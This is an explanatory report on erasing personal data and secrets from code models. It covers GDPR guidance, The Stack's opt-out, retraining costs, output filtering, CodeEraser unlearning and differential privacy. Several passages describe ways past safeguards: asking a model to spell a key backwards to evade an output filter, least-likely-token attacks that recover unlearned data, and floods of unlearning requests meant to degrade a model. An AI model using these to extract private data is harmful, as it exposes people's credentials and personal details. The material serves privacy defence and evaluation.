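The right to erasure applies to a corpus that contains personal data, and to a trained model unless the model is anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) concludes that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous, and leaves regulators to judge each case. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), the French regulator's current guidance, says that large language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data. A code model that reproduces email addresses from licence headers probably contains personal data too.

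CNIL's advice on requests about a model amounts to four steps:

1. **Look for the data.** A developer who still has the corpus can find the person there first, then test whether the model reproduces the data. The person can help by supplying prompts that reveal it. The developer also has to check that the data didn't come from a web search or a connected database.
2. **Report the result.** If the tests neither confirm nor rule out memorization, CNIL recommends telling the person that the model may have memorized their data.
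3. **Consider retraining.** The developer weighs the sensitivity of the data and the risk to the person against the cost of retraining.
4. **Otherwise, filter the output.** According to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*, CNIL prefers general rules that stop a model from producing personal data to a list of blocked names.

The developer may also be able to refuse a valid request. CNIL's *AI and GDPR* accepts that cost, technical impossibility or practical difficulty can sometimes justify refusal, so the person making the request can't count on the developer retraining the model.

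The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) give more specific advice on collecting data from public websites. They recommend excluding some kinds of data during collection, then applying "syntax-based" filters, which would include the pattern rules that scrubbers use. They also recommend measures against memorization. The EDPB invited comments on the draft until 30 October 2026.

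For sensitive categories such as health data and political opinions, the draft's safeguards also include unlearning and monitoring a model's output, according to REVERA's *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI*. Unlearning may not be reliable enough for this, though. Privacy World's legal blog article *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes the draft's admission that models can't easily unlearn, but objects that the draft's requirements don't always reflect this.

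Removing data before training avoids much of this difficulty. An earlier version of the French guidance, CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), recommended leaving a reasonable time between assembling a dataset and training on it, so that people could object first.

### What an opt-out from The Stack can change

BigCode lets programmers remove their code from The Stack. They can use a website called Am I in The Stack to check whether the dataset includes their repositories, then submit a request through GitHub. They can choose which repositories to remove, and can also remove their commits and issues, according to The Turing Way, a handbook on research practice. BigCode checks that the GitHub username on the request matches the owner of the code, then leaves the code out of future versions of the dataset.

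An opt-out removes a whole repository, so it doesn't depend on a detector finding the private data inside. Some people who opted out cited personal data in their code as a reason.

A request to remove code from a training set affects only models trained after the code is removed. Version 1.2 of The Stack, which BigCode used for StarCoder, left out code from people whose requests had arrived by February 2023. BigCode released StarCoder that May. If a programmer had sent a request in June, BigCode could have removed their code from the next version of the dataset, but StarCoder would not have changed. Hughes and colleagues describe removing specific information from a trained model as an open technical challenge, and give this as a reason for redacting personal data before training.

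The request also wouldn't delete existing copies of the dataset, which people had downloaded 50,200 times by 3 May 2023. The Stack's terms require users to switch to the latest usable version, but someone who ignores this still has the old data. BigCode keeps the original 102 terabytes, which only the project's stewards can access.

Copies of the code in other people's repositories are another problem, because the username check only covers the programmer's own. For the same reason, someone who wants their email address removed from another person's project can't use the form and has to write to BigCode instead.

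Only 44 people had opted out when BigCode prepared StarCoder's training data. That number is a poor measure of how many people would want their data removed, because most programmers whose code is in The Stack have probably never heard of it. None of the people BigCode interviewed for its community research wanted to opt out, which could mean that few programmers object, but those participants had learned about the dataset from BigCode.

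### Retraining from the start

Retraining is the most reliable way to remove data from a model. If the new corpus contains no copy of a random key, the new model can't have memorized it. The developer still has to find every copy, but a plain text search is enough when the person requesting removal supplies the exact string.

The main drawback of retraining is cost. Repeating StarCoderBase's training would cost about $1.6 million at $5 per GPU-hour. Handling several removal requests in one run spreads this cost. A single run for all 44 people who opted out of The Stack would cost about $36,000 per person.

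Time is also a constraint. The GDPR normally gives an organization one month to respond to a request, with two more months if needed for complex or numerous requests. Hughes and colleagues report that StarCoder's developers used 512 GPUs, so repeating the training with that many would take about 26 days. A team could meet the three-month deadline if its GPUs were free, but it couldn't retrain the model for every new request.

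Some methods reduce the work by splitting the training data into parts and tracking which part affects which component of the model. The developer then retrains only the affected component. Chu and colleagues consider these methods hard to apply to large code models.

Users also have to switch to the new model. CNIL suggests that developers could require this by contract, but a developer who has published a model's parameters can't delete the copies on other people's computers. Removing some people's data can also make the new model leak other people's, as the experiments on email addresses showed. The developer therefore needs to test it again.

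### Blocking outputs

A developer who runs the model on their own servers can check each response for private data before sending it. This takes effect immediately and leaves the model's abilities intact. A false alarm is also less harmful than in scrubbing, because it spoils one response rather than damaging the training data.

The filter can look for particular strings or for general formats. A list of particular strings is precise, but it is itself private data that the developer has to protect. Storing hashes instead of the strings reduces this risk, though someone who steals the list could still guess short passwords or common names and check whether their hashes are on it. A general rule, such as one that blocks every email address, needs no list, but it makes some of the same mistakes as a scrubber and could block an address that the user had typed in.

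Users may be able to get around either kind of filter. Someone could ask the model to write a key backwards or with spaces between its characters, and the output would no longer match the blocked string.

The filter also protects only the developer's own service, because anyone with a copy of the model can run it without the filter. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, make the same point about some methods that researchers describe as unlearning. These methods alter the prompt or adjust the model's output probabilities but leave the original parameters unchanged, so the private data remains in them.

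### How CodeEraser unlearns a string

Chu and colleagues' method, CodeEraser, changes the model's parameters. The simplest form of unlearning, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by raising the loss. If a model assigns a 99% probability to a token in a key, the loss on that token is 0.01. Raising the loss to 4.6 lowers the probability to 1%.

Gradient ascent on a whole file also makes the model worse at predicting the ordinary code around the key. CodeEraser therefore treats the key and the code differently:

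1. It uses detect-secrets to separate the sensitive strings in a file from the surrounding code.
2. It raises the loss on the sensitive strings.
3. It keeps the loss low on the surrounding code.
4. It compares the new model's probabilities with the original model's. It pushes them apart on the sensitive strings and holds them close on other code that the original model had memorized.
5. It repeats these updates until the average memorization scores for the group of files fall below the model's scores on code it hadn't trained on.

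If s is the sensitive strings, c the surrounding code and r the other memorized code, the program minimizes

−L(s) + γL(c) + λ[−KL(s) + αKL(r)]

L is the ordinary training loss. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the original's and is 0 if they are identical. Chu and colleagues set γ to 0.5, λ to 0.1 and α to 1. In practice, the program alternates between the files to be unlearned and the memorized code to be preserved.

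Suppose a file contains the line `db_password = "sunflower"`. The program makes "sunflower" less likely in that position while training the model to keep writing `db_password = "` and the code that follows.

### How well does CodeEraser work?

Chu and colleagues tested CodeEraser on five models, usually in groups of 32 files. The largest was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open code model with 7 billion parameters. They compared it with gradient ascent on whole files and with a version that also holds the model close to its original behaviour on other code:

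| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Memorization accuracy | HumanEval, one attempt | HumanEval, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.26% | 61.07% | 77.23% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.15% | 40.67% | 57.63% |
| Gradient ascent with a constraint | 16.63% | 48.54% | 69.59% |
| CodeEraser | 8.49% | 61.65% | 76.69% |

All three methods greatly reduced memorization, but only CodeEraser kept the model's programming ability almost intact. The rise from 61.07% to 61.65% on HumanEval equals only about one of its 164 problems, so it doesn't show that unlearning improved the model. Gradient ascent lowered the score by the equivalent of about 33 problems.

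The results were weaker on some other models. CodeParrot's score for one attempt fell from 4.34% to 3.86%, and CodeGen-2B's fell from 24.72% to 23.00%. In CodeGen-350M, memorization accuracy fell only to 45.13%, just below the target of 48.79%.

CodeEraser took about 1,500 seconds of GPU time for 32 files on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, or 47 seconds per file. At $5 per GPU-hour, all 32 files would cost about $2. It needed about 200 GB of memory across four GPUs.

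But unlearning everything a model has memorized would be much harder. Unlearning the 376,740 files above CodeParrot-small's memorization threshold, at 47 seconds each, would take about 4,900 GPU-hours, six times as many as StarPII took to scan StarCoder's much larger corpus.

Removing data after training might damage the model. In tests on CodeParrot, programming scores did not fall noticeably when groups of up to 128 files were removed, but they did at 256 and 512. Chu and colleagues tested no larger groups, but they say that removing 10,000 files, for example, might be too much.

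They also found that removing keys slightly improved CodeParrot's score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and suggested that keys are unusual strings that interfere with the model. The evidence is weak because CodeParrot solves only about seven of the benchmark's 164 problems on the first attempt.

CodeEraser is also limited by its reliance on detect-secrets to find its targets. If a developer uses the same rules for scrubbing and unlearning, a key that the rules miss during scrubbing will escape unlearning too. This matters less when someone requests removal after training, because they can supply the exact string and the developer can search the corpus for it. But Chu and colleagues didn't test unlearning on names, or on passwords that detect-secrets can't find.

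They also measured memorization only on the files they used for unlearning. If a key appears in 1,000 different programs, unlearning it in one of them may not stop the model from producing it in the others. To check, a developer would have to test prompts from several of those programs, including some left out of the unlearning.

HumanEval's short problems rarely involve credentials, so a good score doesn't show whether the model can still write code that connects to a database with a placeholder for the password. Unlearning passwords seems likely to affect that skill.

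### Can people recover unlearned data?

Low memorization accuracy shows that the private string is no longer the model's most likely output, but the string may still affect the model's probabilities in a way that someone can detect.

Hu and colleagues tested removal after training with 400 invented people, each with a birth year, blood type, Canadian postcode and social insurance number. They trained two models, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B, to memorize these details, then used five unlearning methods to try to remove some of the details.

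Their attack uses the fact that gradient ascent can make the correct answer unusually *unlikely*. Here is an example with invented probabilities, for a position where the correct digit is 7 and the attacker considers only digits:

| | Probability of 7 | Probability of each other digit |
|---|---|---|
| Model that memorized the number | 97% | About 0.3% |
| Model after unlearning | 0.0001% | About 11% |
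| Model that never trained on it | About 10% | About 10% |

An attacker can recover the 7 by picking the digit that the unlearned model rates least likely, although picking the most likely digit gives the wrong answer. Picking the least likely digit reveals nothing if the model never trained on the number.

After gradient ascent with a KL constraint, DeepSeek-7B gave nonsensical answers to questions about the postcodes, so unlearning seemed to have succeeded. But picking the least likely letter or digit recovered nearly 97% of the postcodes' characters. The exact percentage isn't very informative, because the test covered only five people's postcodes, with four questions about each. The attack also worked on the other three types of data and on Qwen3-8B, but not on a model that Hu and colleagues had trained without the private details.

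Another method taught the model to refuse questions, for example by answering "I don't know", but the model still had the information. When Hu and colleagues allowed only valid birth years as answers, its average error fell from 0.82 to 0.03 on a scale where 0 is a perfect answer.

Negative preference optimization, a modified form of gradient ascent, resisted recovery best. Even so, a wider search through likely postcodes got closer to the correct ones than random guessing did. Settings that resisted recovery better also tended to damage the model more.

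CodeEraser may have the same weakness, because it also combines gradient ascent with a KL constraint. It reduced Qwen2.5-Coder's memorization accuracy to 8.49%, far below the 41% the model scored on code it hadn't trained on. That code was easier to predict than a random key, so the gap doesn't prove there is a problem. But a model that had never trained on an email address should still predict common endings such as "gmail.com", and a model that avoids them may reveal which addresses it has unlearned.

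Chu and colleagues didn't test for this kind of recovery. It might be harder with API keys because one token can contain several characters, which gives the attacker many more candidates than the ten digits. The attack also requires the model's probabilities and the text before the missing string. Anyone can get the probabilities from an open model, and the surrounding code is often public. Someone may also have saved a copy of the model from before the unlearning, and they wouldn't need this attack.

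Compressing a model may also undo unlearning. To save memory, many users store each parameter in 4 bits, which allows only 16 different values. Unlearning often changes parameters only slightly. If it changes a parameter from 0.41 to 0.39 and compression rounds both values to 0.4, the change disappears.

Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, tested seven unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found that 4-bit compression, but not 8-bit, brought back content the model had seemed to forget. When Hu and colleagues tested compression with private details, however, it recovered little by itself. The effect may depend on the data and the unlearning method, so developers should test the compressed versions that people will use.

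Later training can also undo unlearning, even if it doesn't include the private data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning an unlearned model on harmless text can bring back forgotten content, and attributes this largely to similar syntax in the two sets of text. This could be a particular problem for code, because many settings files have nearly the same structure. A company that fine-tunes an unlearned model on its own settings files might bring back someone else's password, although the study didn't test this case.

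Unlearning could help an attacker find out who asked a developer to remove their data. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, studied models trained to suppress answers about certain subjects. They identified every forgotten subject and reconstructed up to 95% of the forgotten questions, using the data the models were supposed to retain and without access to the models' parameters.

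A developer who accepts many requests also has to protect the model from abuse. *FIT to Forget* (2026) describes an attack in which someone sends a rapid series of unlearning requests to make the model worse. Checking that requests are genuine and processing them in groups would help, but people with valid requests would have to wait longer.

### Filtering and unlearning in other subjects

The best comparisons of filtering with changes after training come from research on dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two words or phrases from a list, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. A gentler version used a trained classifier to check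 the flagged documents in the data for the final training stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the models did about as well on unrelated tests as a model trained on unfiltered data.

The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training did. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly weakened those safeguards, but it didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

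Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge instead. They excluded medical tokens from the loss and, in one version, also replaced them with a marker. Developers can do much the same with private strings. An unfiltered model could match their largest token-filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, at predicting medical text with one 7,000th of the computing. When they dropped whole documents instead, the unfiltered model needed about one 30th. Token filtering also resisted later medical training ten times better than a leading unlearning method.

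Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined the two approaches. They filtered out medical documents, then regularly applied gradient ascent to some of them *during* training. They measured how much medical text it took to bring each model back to the unfiltered model's level:

| Model with about 1 billion parameters | Medical tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million |
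| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, with gradient ascent during training | 2.09 million |

In one experiment, unlearning after training added little to document filtering, while gradient ascent during training made a large difference. The experiment didn't test unlearning on an unfiltered model, so it doesn't directly compare unlearning with filtering.

These results support removing data before training, but they apply only partly to private strings. Medical knowledge is spread over many documents, and a model can work out some of it from related subjects such as biology. A random key can't be worked out from other text, so a model can't learn it if a scrubber removes every copy. Similarly, Hu and colleagues point out that one person's social insurance number can't be inferred from someone else's. Some personal data is easier to guess, such as a work email address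 made from a person's name and employer.

Someone can restore a model's medical knowledge by training it on public medical articles, but to restore a missing key this way, an attacker would already need the key. For secrets, resistance to this kind of training therefore matters less than resistance to clever prompts, inverse guessing and harmless later training.

Gradient ascent during training might make keys easier to recover. It could make the correct characters unusually unlikely, and Hu and colleagues used that pattern to recover postcodes. Nobody has tested this, but excluding a key from the loss avoids the problem because it neither raises nor lowers the key's probability.

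Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about biological threats when given a relevant passage. A coding assistant that reads a user's project can likewise repeat a password from it, however well the assistant's developer cleaned the training data.

### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect a model. The usual method caps the effect of each record on every update and then adds random noise. For a code model, a record might be one file. If D and D′ are two datasets that differ by one record, and S is any set of possible results, the training method M must satisfy

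Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy. Suppose ε is 2 and δ is small enough to ignore. If a model trained without a file had a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing the key in that file, training on the file could raise the chance to at most about seven in a trillion.

This protection's main advantage over scrubbing is that it doesn't depend on a detector recognizing the key. But it weakens quickly when a key appears in several files. For ten files, the limit in the example rises to about one in 2,000, and for 100 files it gives no useful protection. Developers would still need deduplication and scrubbing for repeated secrets.

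The noise that differential privacy adds also makes it harder for a model to learn rare patterns, and Chu and colleagues warn of a significant loss in performance. A code model could become worse at handling uncommon programming languages and libraries. Differential privacy has to be part of training from the start, so it can't repair an existing model. It also doesn't delete a person's data, although it could help a developer argue that the data had little effect on the model.

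### The methods compared

| Method | Cost | Coverage | Late requests | Verification | Harm to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning before training | 800 GPU-hours for StarPII to scan StarCoder's data, plus labelling | Strings that the detector finds | Helps only future models | Developers can search for known strings, but estimating misses takes many labelled files | Usually small, but false alarms can damage code |
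| Retraining | 320,256 GPU-hours for a model like StarCoderBase | All data removed from the new corpus | Works, but is practical only for groups of requests | Strong if the developer can show that the corpus contains no copies | Little direct harm, but other people's data may become easier to extract |
| Unlearning with CodeEraser | About 47 seconds of GPU time per file for a 7-billion-parameter model | Strings that the developer identifies, tested on up to 512 files at once | Works quickly for small groups | Weak, because data that seems forgotten may be recoverable | Small for most models at 32 files, with a noticeable decline at 256 |
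| Blocking outputs | A check on every response | Strings or formats that the filter recognizes | Works at once on the developer's own service | Easy to test on known strings, but users may find ways around it | None, but it can block harmless responses |
| Revoking a key | Very low, plus the work of replacing the key | Secrets only | Works at once, wherever copies exist | Strong, because the owner can try the old key | None |
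| Differentially private training | A full training run with extra computation | Every training record, but with weak protection for repeated strings | Can't change an existing model | A mathematical guarantee, if the developer implements it correctly | Can be large, especially for rare patterns |
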